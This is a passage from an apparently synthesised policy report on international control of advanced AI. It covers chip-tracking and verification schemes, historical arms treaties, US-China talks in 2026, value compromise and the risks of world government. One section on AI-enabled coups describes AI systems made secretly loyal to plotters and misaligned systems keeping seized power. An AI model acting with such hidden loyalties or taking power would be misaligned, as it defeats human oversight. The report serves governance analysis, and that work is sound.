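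### How inspectors would find the chips

Under the draft, anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, a generous estimate, 16 of them would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. A small laboratory could therefore reach the range that requires approval without owning enough chips to be subject to monitoring, but it would be unlikely to reach the prohibited range before someone noticed or the chips became obsolete.

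New chips are fairly easy to track because a handful of companies control most of the supply chain. Finding chips that customers already own is harder. The coalition's police and intelligence agencies would compare sales records with owners' declarations, look for unexplained electricity use, listen to whistleblowers and demand inspections of suspicious sites. Scher and colleagues reject a voluntary register because the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding chips. Monitoring only new chips would not be enough either, since the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, even if they are a small share of the total.

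### How inspectors would check what the chips do

Inspectors inside a data centre would have to tell whether its chips were running existing models, which the draft allows, or training new ones. At first they would need continuous physical access. Scher and colleagues want chips with built-in, tamper-resistant monitors that would make most visits unnecessary, but engineers still have to develop them. Methods for checking chips remotely are also at an early stage, and an owner could defeat some of them by refusing to update the chips' software.

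*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), by the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit, describes a way to check a training run without watching every step. During training, the chips occasionally save a digital fingerprint of the model. The developer later gives inspectors a record of how it trained the model. The inspectors repeat a few randomly chosen segments on trusted computers and compare the results with the fingerprints. If 5 per cent of the segments in the record are false, repeating 60 randomly chosen segments exposes the fraud about 95 per cent of the time. Inspectors can therefore be fairly confident about a very large run after repeating only a small part of it.

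*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) combines this kind of technical check with others in six largely independent approaches. One relies on security features in the chips, two on separate devices attached to the chips, and three on people, through measures such as whistleblower programmes. If each approach had a 40 per cent chance of catching a violation and their failures were unrelated, at least one would catch it about 95 per cent of the time. But their failures could easily be related, since a state that keeps a whole facility secret avoids every check on the chips there. Baker and colleagues also warn that some of the devices do not exist yet or have not faced serious attempts to defeat them.

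States could begin with methods that already work, such as declarations, sales records, interviews and visits to known data centres. Confidential checks on what thousands of chips are computing need further research. They would let a rival verify a training run without learning commercial or military secrets.

### Where detection would fail

Hidden data centres are the most obvious weakness. At the same speed and price per chip as before, a secret cluster of 1,600 H100s would cost about $50 million and reach the prohibited level in a week. A run a hundred times larger, finished within three months, would take about 13,000 chips costing $400 million. These would draw something like 20 megawatts, but an electric steel furnace can use several times as much, so electricity use alone might not reveal the project. Scher and colleagues think that large secret government facilities probably did not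 exist in 2025, but that states may build some as they recognise AI's strategic value. There will also be more chips to find the longer governments wait to sign an agreement.

Better algorithms would undermine the limits even if inspectors found every chip. In recent years they have cut the computation needed for a given ability by about two-thirds each year. If that continued, in two and a half years a single H100 could do what the permitted 16 can do now. Inspectors would then have to watch ordinary offices and eventually home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider undesirable even if possible. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of about seven, equivalent to nearly two years of normal progress. A completely different approach might need so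 few chips that the treaty would be of little use.

The ban on research is meant to prevent this, and enforcing it depends on monitoring researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. Inspectors could interview them and protect those who reported violations. They would also examine the medium-sized training runs that the draft allows, because an unfamiliar method would suggest forbidden research. But ideas take up no space and use no electricity, so a small, secretive team could be very hard to detect.

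A state might also break the agreement openly. Because the draft leaves existing chips in place so that people can keep using today's AI, a government could expel the inspectors and start training almost at once. If the coalition had destroyed the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues accept the greater risk because they think a harsher treaty would attract less support. The coalition would respond to violations with diplomatic pressure, visa bans, export controls and economic sanctions. If those failed, its members could disrupt the project by other means, which the draft does not specify. This threat might work against a small country, but making it against the United States or China would be close to threatening war.

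Finally, the draft assumes that the most dangerous models do not exist yet. Once a model can do much of the work of AI research, governments have to control its use as well as the training of its successors, which requires far more intrusive inspections. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues wrote that their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately. Each new generation of models makes that claim harder to defend.

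### How much certainty a state needs

No inspection system would catch every violation, but an imperfect one may still give a state enough confidence to hold back. Suppose a government thinks its rival is equally likely to be complying or cheating, and inspections that would catch a cheat 80 per cent of the time find nothing. The chance that the rival is complying then rises from 50 to 83 per cent. In the earlier trust dilemma, where racing alone carried a 40 per cent risk of disaster, a state had to be 64 per cent sure that its rival would hold back before it did so itself. A clean result from inspections that catch about 45 per cent of cheats would give it that much confidence.

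The calculation is too favourable in at least two ways. It treats a violation discovered after two years the same as one discovered after two weeks, although a cheat might finish its system within two years. It also assumes that the government starts out thinking cheating and compliance equally likely. If the government is instead 80 per cent sure that its rival is cheating, an inspection of the same quality that finds nothing leaves it only 56 per cent sure of compliance. Verification can lead moderately distrustful governments to cooperate, but deeply distrustful ones would first need much better inspections or some improvement in relations.

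### What became of earlier agreements

Greenwood finds that arms control agreements have rarely stopped a superpower from developing a technology that it wanted and was able to build. Three treaties from the late twentieth century show how pessimistic we should therefore be about agreements on AI.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty achieved its aims for many years. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed it in December 1987. It banned all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991, the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 846 American and 1,846 Soviet. Inspectors watched the destruction and visited bases at short notice. For 13 years, each country also kept inspectors at the gates of a missile factory in the other.

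But both sides kept thousands of nuclear weapons that the treaty did not cover, so they could still destroy each other after giving up one category of missile. In 2014, the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile. Russia denied it, years of argument failed to resolve the dispute, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. The episode shows that a state can believe it has detected a violation and still have no good way to stop it.

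The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, reached much further. It has 193 member states, which declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. In July 2023, the treaty's own inspectorate confirmed that members had destroyed all of it. Its inspectors also visit ordinary chemical plants, because many ingredients of chemical weapons have peaceful uses. The treaty lets a member demand an inspection of any suspicious site in another member state, but no member used this power in the treaty's first 25 years. Syria joined in 2013 and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents, yet an international investigation found that its government used the nerve agent sarin again in 2017.

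The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development and production of biological weapons but has no inspectors. It did not stop the Soviet Union, which had helped negotiate it, from expanding its own programme under the cover of a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. At its height, the programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax from a military plant in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious, but learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist in it, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

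### Which features carry over to AI

Like the missiles covered by the INF Treaty, AI chips are made in a few factories, can be counted by inspectors, and need conspicuous buildings when kept in large numbers. Inspectors could be stationed at the plants that make advanced chips, as they were at the gates of missile plants. Data centres are more like chemical plants, since most of what they do is harmless and their owners have trade secrets to protect. The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that governments will let foreign inspectors into private industry if the rules limit what they may look at.

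Algorithms are like germs in that they are easy to copy and hide, and the same research can serve good and bad ends. The Soviet Union kept a large biological weapons programme going for some 14 years before a leading insider revealed its extent to the West, which gives reason to doubt that whistleblowers could enforce a ban on AI research. A democracy would also find it harder to keep so many people silent, so an agreement that depended on whistleblowers would expose American violations more readily than Chinese ones. The United States might refuse to sign for that reason.

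The biggest difference between advanced AI and the weapons limited by past agreements is how much states want it. Most armies had come to see poison gas as having limited use, and the superpowers could do without their medium-range missiles. The United States and China don't regard advanced AI as dispensable, and by Greenwood's standard they are the two states least likely to give it up.

But this depends on what governments think they would be building. In 1969, President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme, partly because he thought such weapons added little to the nuclear arsenal. Soviet leaders concluded the opposite about much the same technology. A government convinced that superintelligence would escape its control would not want to build it, and Greenwood's finding would then be less of an obstacle. Inspections could reassure that government about its rival,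 but they could not convince it that superintelligence would escape its control.

Time is also short compared with how long past arms control agreements took. Six years passed between Reagan's first proposal to eliminate medium-range missiles and the signing of the INF Treaty, and negotiations on chemical weapons lasted more than a decade. Scher and colleagues propose to build up to their treaty in stages, beginning with openness and confidence-building measures. They concede that the political will for the full treaty does not exist, and they repeated this when they republished the work in July 2026.

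### Talks between Washington and Beijing in 2026

The US and Chinese governments have begun with the easiest steps. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). In September, officials held a first AI dialogue in the United States during a round of trade talks, according to a Chinese commerce ministry briefing reported in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it. Including AI in trade talks gives it a regular place in the relationship, but could also put the dialogue at risk if the trade truce, which runs until 10 January 2027, collapses.

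Trump and Xi endorsed the dialogue and the incident channel at their summit in Washington later that month. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes two nearly identical official statements. In both, the countries say they will "exchange views on risks and benefits" and set up a communication channel for incidents. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese State Council promised it "in November 2026". The American text uses "SI", for "super intelligence", instead of "AI" because Trump prefers that name. Neither quoted passage mentions limits or inspections.

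The White House gave no opening date for the US-China communication channel on AI incidents. It also did not say which incidents would justify using the channel or what information each side would share, as InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted. The investor Stephen Wu, quoted by The Straits Times, asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model or a market crash, and who would answer at each end. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former White House official, thought these limited results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. According to VOA, he told a panel that the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

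The governments also disagree about where to make rules. Asked whether China had adopted the American preference for a narrow safety channel, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the United Nations should remain the main forum for governing AI, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026). But at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not allow it. Xi told him the same day that their countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

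On 20 November, back in Washington, Trump announced that he and Xi had agreed on "some joint guardrails, the two of us". In September, he had written that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. The two statements may be consistent, because he could reject worldwide rules and still accept a private arrangement with China. For now, the guardrails are only an intention. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not explain what they would be, when the countries would negotiate them or how they would apply.

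The unwritten understanding between the United States and China that humans should take part in military decisions is hardly firmer. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance. Even if they agreed on which decisions it covers, an inspector would struggle to tell whether an officer had thought about a machine's recommendation or simply approved it. This may be the hardest to verify of all the rules the two countries have discussed.

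It is unclear whether the exchange due in November took place. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two sides had confirmed a second round for the 27th, after several rounds of preparation in person and online. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen eight days before that date, which would satisfy a loose reading of the September promise. But a discussion between two presidents during an hour-long meeting is a poor substitute for a working session where officials could decide what counts as an incident and who answers the call.

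### Rivalry during the talks

Cooperation on AI did not slow US-Chinese competition over chips. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that in the week of the Shenzhen summit, the Trump administration tightened scrutiny of chip exports to several countries and restricted Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips abroad. A few days earlier, the United States and nine partners, including Japan, India and Britain, had signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains from hostile states. China's foreign ministry objected to closed "small circles" in AI, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】美與9國構建AI供應鏈安全框架* (2026). UDN's *大陸澳洲共建AI對話機制* reported that China was meanwhile arranging a dialogue with Australia, one of the nine, on the safety, governance and uses of AI.

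Export controls help the prospects for a treaty by preserving the narrow supply chain that would make it possible to track chips, but they also hurt them by pushing China to develop its own chips. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese customers were ordering few of the Nvidia H200 chips that Washington allowed them to buy, because China was trying to build a domestic industry. If it succeeds, American export records will be much less useful for estimating how many chips China has, and inspectors will depend on getting access to Chinese factories.

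Trump and Xi still have political reasons to keep talking. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes the warmth of their third meeting of the year and reports that they expected to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December. Kyle Chan, the Brookings scholar who considers an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely, thinks Trump is more willing to hold such talks because he is confident in the American lead. If Chan is right, a Chinese breakthrough might make Trump less willing.

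### Appeals for a slower pace and the White House accord

Pressure for a slowdown in 2026 came largely from people who build AI. In his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei proposed three steps: letting independent evaluators work inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed only to admitting evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit them, the news agency ANI reported. These promises are easier to keep than a promise to slow down, because a company can admit evaluators without waiting for its rivals. Employees of AI companies also published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". A few days after Amodei's essay, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

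On 23 September, Altman and Amodei briefed the United Nations Security Council on the dangers of AI. But Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported at the end of the month.

On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. It includes no foreign government or company and does not require anyone to slow AI development. It could still help with an international agreement, since auditors who already know a company's systems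 could later check its compliance with a treaty.

The appeals continued after the Shenzhen summit. On 22 November, Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote the strategy of deterrence by mutual sabotage and is now Meta's chief AI officer, warned in an essay against a "handover" of society to AI. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared the essay and called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, VOA reports. Such statements do not bind anyone, but they may change what governments want, which is very important given Greenwood's finding.

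### Commitments and statements

The main texts and announcements of late 2026 differ greatly in what they oblige anyone to do:

| Measure | Status | Means of checking or enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue and incident channel (September) | Political commitment in parallel official statements | None announced |
| White House accord (September) | Voluntary agreement between Trump and six companies | Outside auditors; no legal penalty |
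| Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI (September) | Promises by the companies | The evaluators themselves |
| American limits on chip exports and remote access (November) | US government rule | American law |
| Human involvement in military decisions (November) | Oral understanding, reported by Bessent | None announced |
| "Joint guardrails" (November) | Announcement by Trump | None announced |

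The export rule is the only measure in the table with the force of law, and it restricts a rival rather than committing the two countries to joint obligations. The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that even a binding treaty can fail if nobody checks compliance, so political commitments without checks deserve even less confidence. They may still be useful. States must agree on what to count before they can observe a limit like the one in the INF Treaty, and a dialogue that settles the definition of an AI incident would at least give them practice at agreeing on terms.

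None of these measures, as the governments and news reports describe them, addresses astronomical suffering or the welfare of AI systems. The body of MIRI's report mentions neither subject. But the phrase "risks and benefits" in the September statements is broad enough to cover both, so either government could put suffering on the agenda.

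## Shared control of AI: compromise between values and the danger of lasting tyranny

Any agreement on who controls advanced AI also affects whose values the AI will serve. If one side wins a race, the AI will serve the loser's values only if the winner shares them. A negotiated settlement could let each side secure what it cares about most, which for some people is protection against extreme suffering. But an institution that could force great powers to keep such a settlement might also be able to rule them permanently.

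### An even gamble and a compromise

In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagines two movements racing to control the first AGI. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, including the suffering in them. Animal welfarists want to end that suffering, even if most wild habitats disappear. Each movement values total victory at 100 and defeat at 0, and each has an even chance of winning, so the expected value of fighting is 50 for both.

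Suppose the welfarists offer to remove only 60 per cent of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists would miss least, such as insects that no larger animal depends on. The ecologists might consider this about 60 per cent as good as victory. Both movements would then get 60 per cent of the value of victory for certain, instead of 50 per cent on average. The philosopher Toby Ord later called such exchanges "moral trade" in a 2015 paper of that name.

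The gain can be much larger if one side wants resources and the other only wants to prevent certain kinds of suffering. Suppose two powers, the builders and the protectors, are competing for AI and, through it, for the resources of space. The builders want as many resources as they can get. The protectors mainly want to stop artificial workers from suffering, and would leave space empty if they won. Using only workers that cannot suffer would reduce the builders' output by 5 per cent. In a compromise, the builders take 90 per cent of the resources and promise to use only such workers. The protectors use the other 10 per cent for inspections, which prevent 95 per cent of the suffering.

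| Outcome | Value to the builders | Value to the protectors |
|---|---|---|
| Builders win outright | 100 | 0 |
| Protectors win outright | 0 | 100 |
| Even gamble | 50 | 50 |
| Compromise | 85.5 | 95 |

Both powers do far better under the compromise than by gambling. The gamble carries an even chance of full-scale suffering, while the compromise leaves a twentieth of that amount. The deal would fail if, for example, using painless workers cut the builders' output by 60 per cent. The same terms would then be worth only 36 to them, and they would rather gamble.

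The protectors also have to consider whether the builders will keep their word. If a broken deal leaves the protectors with nothing, they should still prefer a deal to the gamble as long as the chance of betrayal is below about 47 per cent. Builders with a 90 per cent chance of victory would refuse a deal worth 85.5, but they might accept one in which they kept all the resources and only had to use some of them to make their workers painless. That deal would be worth 95, so only a power more than 95 per cent sure of winning would refuse it.

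Tomasik accepts that power decides who gets what in such bargains. If the ecologists had an 80 per cent chance of winning, they could expect 80 per cent of what they want without a deal, and the welfarists 20 per cent. He applies the Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule that picks the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains. Under the trade-off he assumes between the two causes, the ecologists get about 88 per cent of what they want and the welfarists about 34 per cent. The weaker side gains more from the deal but still gets much less of what it wants than the stronger side.

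### How much there is to trade

Fear of losing everything is a second reason to compromise. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives an example in which the United States and China each control 10 units of resources. The winner of a race would control 10,000 and the loser 1. If each government values every tenfold increase in resources equally, a race with even odds is worth only as much to it as a guaranteed 100 units, while an equal split gives each side 5,000. Both would prefer the equal split unless one had more than about a 92 per cent chance of winning.

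Some values give their holders less reason to compromise. A movement that wants to create as many happy minds as possible may value the second half of the universe as much as the first, which would make it indifferent between a guaranteed half and an even chance of everything. Tomasik also describes an agent that values a happy brain in proportion to the square of its size. This agent would value an even chance of all the matter in reach twice as much as a guaranteed half. He thinks such agents are rare.

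Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, contrasts two cases. If most people want a pleasant civilisation in the Milky Way, and a few utilitarians want to fill the other galaxies with happy beings, both groups can get almost everything they want. But two religions that agree on the importance of worship and disagree about which god deserves it have little to trade. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that very rich people with superintelligent advisers may be more likely than people today to have unlimited aims, which would reduce the gains from trade.

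That warning applies less to preventing suffering. The builders in the example have unlimited aims, but they gain from the deal because the protectors do not want most of what the builders want. Moorhouse and MacAskill likewise expect that a minority who cared about artificial minds could offer an indifferent majority something in return for treating those minds much better, if the majority would give up little by doing so.

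Moral conviction can still prevent compromise. Tomasik refers to research on "sacred values", which people refuse to trade for money. Offering money makes them less willing to compromise, although they may give up one sacred value in return for another. Protectors who regarded all deliberate suffering as intolerable might reject the compromise because a twentieth of the suffering would remain. They would then face a gamble that leads, on average, to ten times as much suffering as the compromise.

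### Threats and beings with no seat at the table

Bargaining also gives each side a reason to make threats. Suppose the builders commit themselves to creating extra suffering if they win without a deal. Because the protectors care about suffering, they rate that outcome at −100 instead of 0. The gamble is now worth 0 to them, so they would accept a deal that prevented only a tenth of the suffering. The builders would keep nearly everything without carrying out the threat.

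If someone carries out threats, the damage could outweigh all the gains from trade. *Better Futures*, Forethought's collection of the series that includes *Convergence and Compromise*, gives an example in a footnote where executed threats use up 1 per cent of all resources. If bad things count as much as good ones, the future loses two percentage points of its value. If they count a hundred times as much, as they might on a downside-focused view, the future is worse than nothing. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that law would solve the problem. Existing laws forbid many kinds of blackmail but not all value-destroying threats, perhaps because it is hard to draw the line objectively. Surrogate goals might reduce the harm, but a settlement would also need its own rules against threats.

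Beings with no power cannot bargain. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that farmed chickens cannot organise, strike or argue their case, as oppressed groups of people have done. Artificial minds might be even worse off, because their makers could design them never to complain, and even to enjoy servitude that is nonetheless bad for them.

A compromise therefore helps such beings only as far as at least one of the parties cares about them. If two powers that were both indifferent to artificial workers shared the universe equally, neither would have a reason to spend 5 per cent of its output on painless methods, and the workers would suffer as much as if either power had won. A settlement between the American and Chinese governments could be fair to both countries and still be disastrous for anyone who had no say in it.

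Tomasik imagines a smaller-scale compromise. A company trains robots with an effective but painful method, and campaigners demand a ban. After a long fight, the legislature allows this only when the company convinces an ethics committee that the method is necessary. An international agreement could set up a similar committee, whose members would represent animals and artificial minds and could veto the most harmful practices. But these members would depend on governments to appoint them, and they would often have to guess what those they represented felt. Ordinary majority voting would offer less protection, since a majority can ignore whatever it does not value.

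### Bostrom's case for global surveillance

Someone has to enforce a settlement, and Bostrom argues that some technologies may require stronger enforcement than any society has ever had. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that almost certainly devastates any civilisation that discovers it, unless that civilisation is much better governed than ours. He thinks humanity has so far avoided drawing one through luck.

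Two gaps in government make the world vulnerable. States cannot reliably stop small groups within their borders from doing things that nearly everybody abhors, and no global body can reliably solve the worst coordination problems between states when vital interests give them a reason to defect. Closing only one gap is not enough, because governments could still race each other if every country had perfect policing, and a terrorist with a home laboratory could still act if governments cooperated perfectly. Bostrom concludes that there is some reason to strengthen surveillance, preventive policing and global governance, though other considerations could outweigh it.

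He told the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell that his paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance" but describes what a general capacity to stabilise civilisation would require. Cherwell also reports that he suggested to Chris Anderson, the head of the TED conferences, a system of mass surveillance in which every person would wear a monitoring device.

Controlling advanced AI would require states to monitor everyone only if better algorithms let small groups build dangerous systems on ordinary computers. An early agreement that slowed research might therefore reduce the need for mass surveillance, which a late agreement might depend on.

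### Caplan's warning about world government

In *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) fears world government more than most of the global catastrophes it is meant to prevent, and argues that people who turn to it for protection may be preparing the way for a greater catastrophe. According to an extract on the economics site Econlib (2008), he assigned a 5 per cent probability to a totalitarian world government that emerges within the next thousand years and lasts for at least another thousand, which he calls a guess made "despite the complexity" of the question.

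Caplan argues that because dictators die, a totalitarian regime lasts only if each generation of leaders is as committed as the last. In the twentieth century, successors often were not. Nikita Khrushchev relaxed Stalin's terror, and Deng Xiaoping abandoned much of Mao's economic system. In an earlier extract on Econlib (2005), Caplan explains that rival free countries make this problem worse. To keep up with them, a regime has to let its future leaders learn about the outside world, which weakens their faith in the system. A totalitarian regime would therefore be more likely to last if technology solved the problem of succession and if no free countries were left.

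Advanced AI could help make a tyranny last. A ruler might use it to live far longer, or leave power to AI systems that would pursue his goals without ageing or abandoning them. Joint control of AI could add to the danger if it turned into a world government. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* adds that people can leave a badly governed country but would have nowhere to go under a world government.

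Caplan's argument applies much less to a treaty that leaves states separate. If the United States and China agreed to limit AI and inspect each other's chips, their citizens could still compare the two systems, and each government would still have to worry about falling behind in everything else. The danger of lasting tyranny would grow if the two governments also helped each other suppress opposition.

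Caplan also compares world government mainly with a world that copes without one. The sociologist James Hughes (2008), in *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*, answered people who stressed the risks of government by pointing out that anarchy has risks too. If the chance of extinction from an uncontrolled AI race is well above 5 per cent, Caplan's estimate alone does not settle whether world government is worth the risk. It is still a reason to prefer the weakest institution that can stop the race.

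### How AI could help a few people seize power

Tyranny could arise without a world government. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine how a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to take over a state. The summary in Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* lists leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely plotters, and includes established democracies among the possible targets.

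Dictators today depend on soldiers and officials who can refuse orders. AI could remove this check on their power in three ways. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him. A developer could make AI systems secretly loyal to people plotting to seize power, and an army might install them because buyers and inspectors would find the loyalty hard to detect. And a few people could have exclusive access to AI that surpassed the best human experts in strategy, hacking and weapons design.

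A joint international project could help with the first two problems. Governments that distrusted each other would all want to check whose orders the systems followed, and a plotter would have to deceive all their inspectors. But if the project banned comparable systems elsewhere, nobody outside could stop a group that gained control of it.

A coup could also lead to AI takeover. A reader commented in a discussion of *AI-enabled coups* that a plotter who cannot rely on people has to trust AI systems to seize power, and has few people left to keep those systems under control. Misaligned systems could then keep the power for themselves.

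### Why a lasting tyranny could be worse than the risk it removes

A secure world dictator might still make extinction less likely. With no rivals, he would have no reason to race, and he could ban any technology he feared. According to a passage in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which includes Caplan's chapter, totalitarian regimes are worse at foreseeing disasters but in some ways better equipped to handle those they take seriously. One reader replied that such regimes are themselves continuous disasters and few natural disasters have killed as many people as Stalin's famines.

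The report's earlier models show how much risk of tyranny such protection could justify. Suppose a world authority halves extinction risk from 10 to 5 per cent but raises the chance of a lasting tyranny, given survival, from 5 to 15 per cent. Suppose also that Flourishing is 10 per cent and the s-risk 1 per cent in a free future, and that under tyranny they are 2 per cent and 10 per cent respectively.

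| | Without the authority | With the authority |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk | 10% | 5% |
| Chance of lasting tyranny, given survival | 5% | 15% |
| Value of the future (Surviving × Flourishing) | 8.6% | 8.4% |
| Total s-risk | 1.3% | 2.2% |

The authority makes the future worse on both measures, although it prevents half of all extinctions. It would be worth having on the upside-focused measure if it kept the chance of tyranny below about 11 per cent, but on the downside-focused measure it would have to reduce that chance from its previous level to about 4 per cent or less. These numbers are as speculative as the earlier ones, but they illustrate why people who worry about suffering should look especially closely at who would run a global authority.

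Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that a dictator with superintelligent advisers would work out what is truly good and then do it, though a surprising number of their readers expected this. A ruler may have no interest in moral reflection, or may choose advisers who share his worldview, as politicians do now. And if there are no objective moral facts, people who reflect carefully from different starting points have little reason to reach the same conclusions.

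A dictator also leaves nobody to trade with. In the example, the protectors could save most of the artificial workers because they had power of their own. Under one ruler, the workers would depend entirely on whether he cared. A reader quoted in a discussion of *How to make the future better* worried that competition in a decentralised world might derail philosophical progress. It might, but a decentralised world can change course if it goes wrong, whereas a permanent dictatorship can do so only if the dictator chooses to.

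### Limited mandates and expiry dates

One way to avoid tyranny is to give an international body only as much power as its task requires. An inspectorate could have the right to count chips, visit data centres and report violations, but no army, no powerful AI of its own and no authority over speech or domestic politics. Member states would have to enforce its findings. A would-be dictator would gain little by capturing such a body, though he might use false reports to justify attacking a rival. But a great power could defy the inspectors.

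A wider bargain over future resources is harder to limit, and there are reasons to make one early. Forethought compares it to insurance, which has to be bought before the house burns down. Two powers that each fear defeat may both want to share, but once one expects to win, it has no reason to. Distance will eventually be an obstacle too. Tomasik thinks the easiest time to divide the universe is before anyone sends out probes to settle it. If civilisation spread across the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies 110 million light years wide, a single round of talks could take 110 million years.

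But people who bargain early have not yet had time to reflect, and a permanent bargain would bind later generations to their mistakes. Forethought suggests that an expiry date, or a limit to certain resources, could make such agreements more modest. For example, states could agree early to preserve a balance of power and let their successors decide most questions about how to use that power.

An expiry date protects people only if the parties can still refuse new terms when it arrives. Forethought describes how two powers might keep that ability by growing at the same pace and punishing small violations. This requires that each can observe the other's strength, that no single violation is decisive, and that both value future cooperation. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 followed a similar logic by limiting defences against nuclear missiles, so that neither superpower could attack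 without fear of retaliation. The arrangement fails if one side makes a sudden breakthrough, which an intelligence explosion might bring.

### Intelsat as a model for a joint project

A joint project to build AGI would need stronger safeguards than an inspectorate, because it would own the most powerful technology in the world. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, draws on the example of Intelsat, an organisation that countries set up to build and own a global system of communications satellites. Others have compared an AGI project to the Manhattan Project or to CERN, the European physics laboratory, but MacAskill and Hadshar expect people to use AGI mainly for commerce, as they used satellites.

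Intelsat began in 1964 with a small group of countries and interim terms that favoured the United States. A permanent agreement replaced these terms in 1973 and reduced American control. This shows that a leading country can share a strategic technology and later accept a smaller role. Intelsat is weaker evidence about AGI, because owning most of the world's communications satellites would never have let the United States overpower everyone else.

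In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), MacAskill turns the model into a detailed plan, though he expects many of the details to be wrong. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban frontier training outside the project and hire one or more companies to do the work. Countries that agreed not to train frontier models would receive a share of the equity, cheap but restricted access to the AI, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty.

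The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes and could settle most questions alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI and when to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). Each founder would hold part of the encrypted model, and six founders would have to cooperate to unlock it. The data centres would have kill switches that the leaders of all the founding countries could use if the American government tried to take over the project.

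MacAskill argues that a coalition of democracies is less likely to become a dictatorship than a single democracy, because each member fears the others and few democratic leaders want to be dictators. If one leader in ten does, a country acting alone has a 10 per cent chance of being led by such a person. The chance that at least six of a coalition's nine leaders want to be dictators would be about 1 in 16,000 if their ambitions were unrelated. That estimate is far too optimistic, because political movements often spread across several countries at once, and one American president would still control the ordinary votes and half the data centres.

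The voting rule also has a possible gap. The founders would hold 67 per cent of the equity and countries in good standing 10 per cent. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23 per cent, but companies would have no vote. If companies bought all 23 per cent, the United States would own 52 of the 77 percentage points held by countries, or just over two-thirds. Unless the treaty fixed the American vote at 52 per cent, the need for six founders' support would then be the only formal check on major decisions.

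Kill switches and divided models would make it harder to seize the project, but they might not stop a determined government. American officials who controlled the buildings could try to disable the switches or copy a model while it was running. Each extra switch would also give spies another target. In a discussion of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, one reader objected that a project with many members could hardly keep its technology from spreading.

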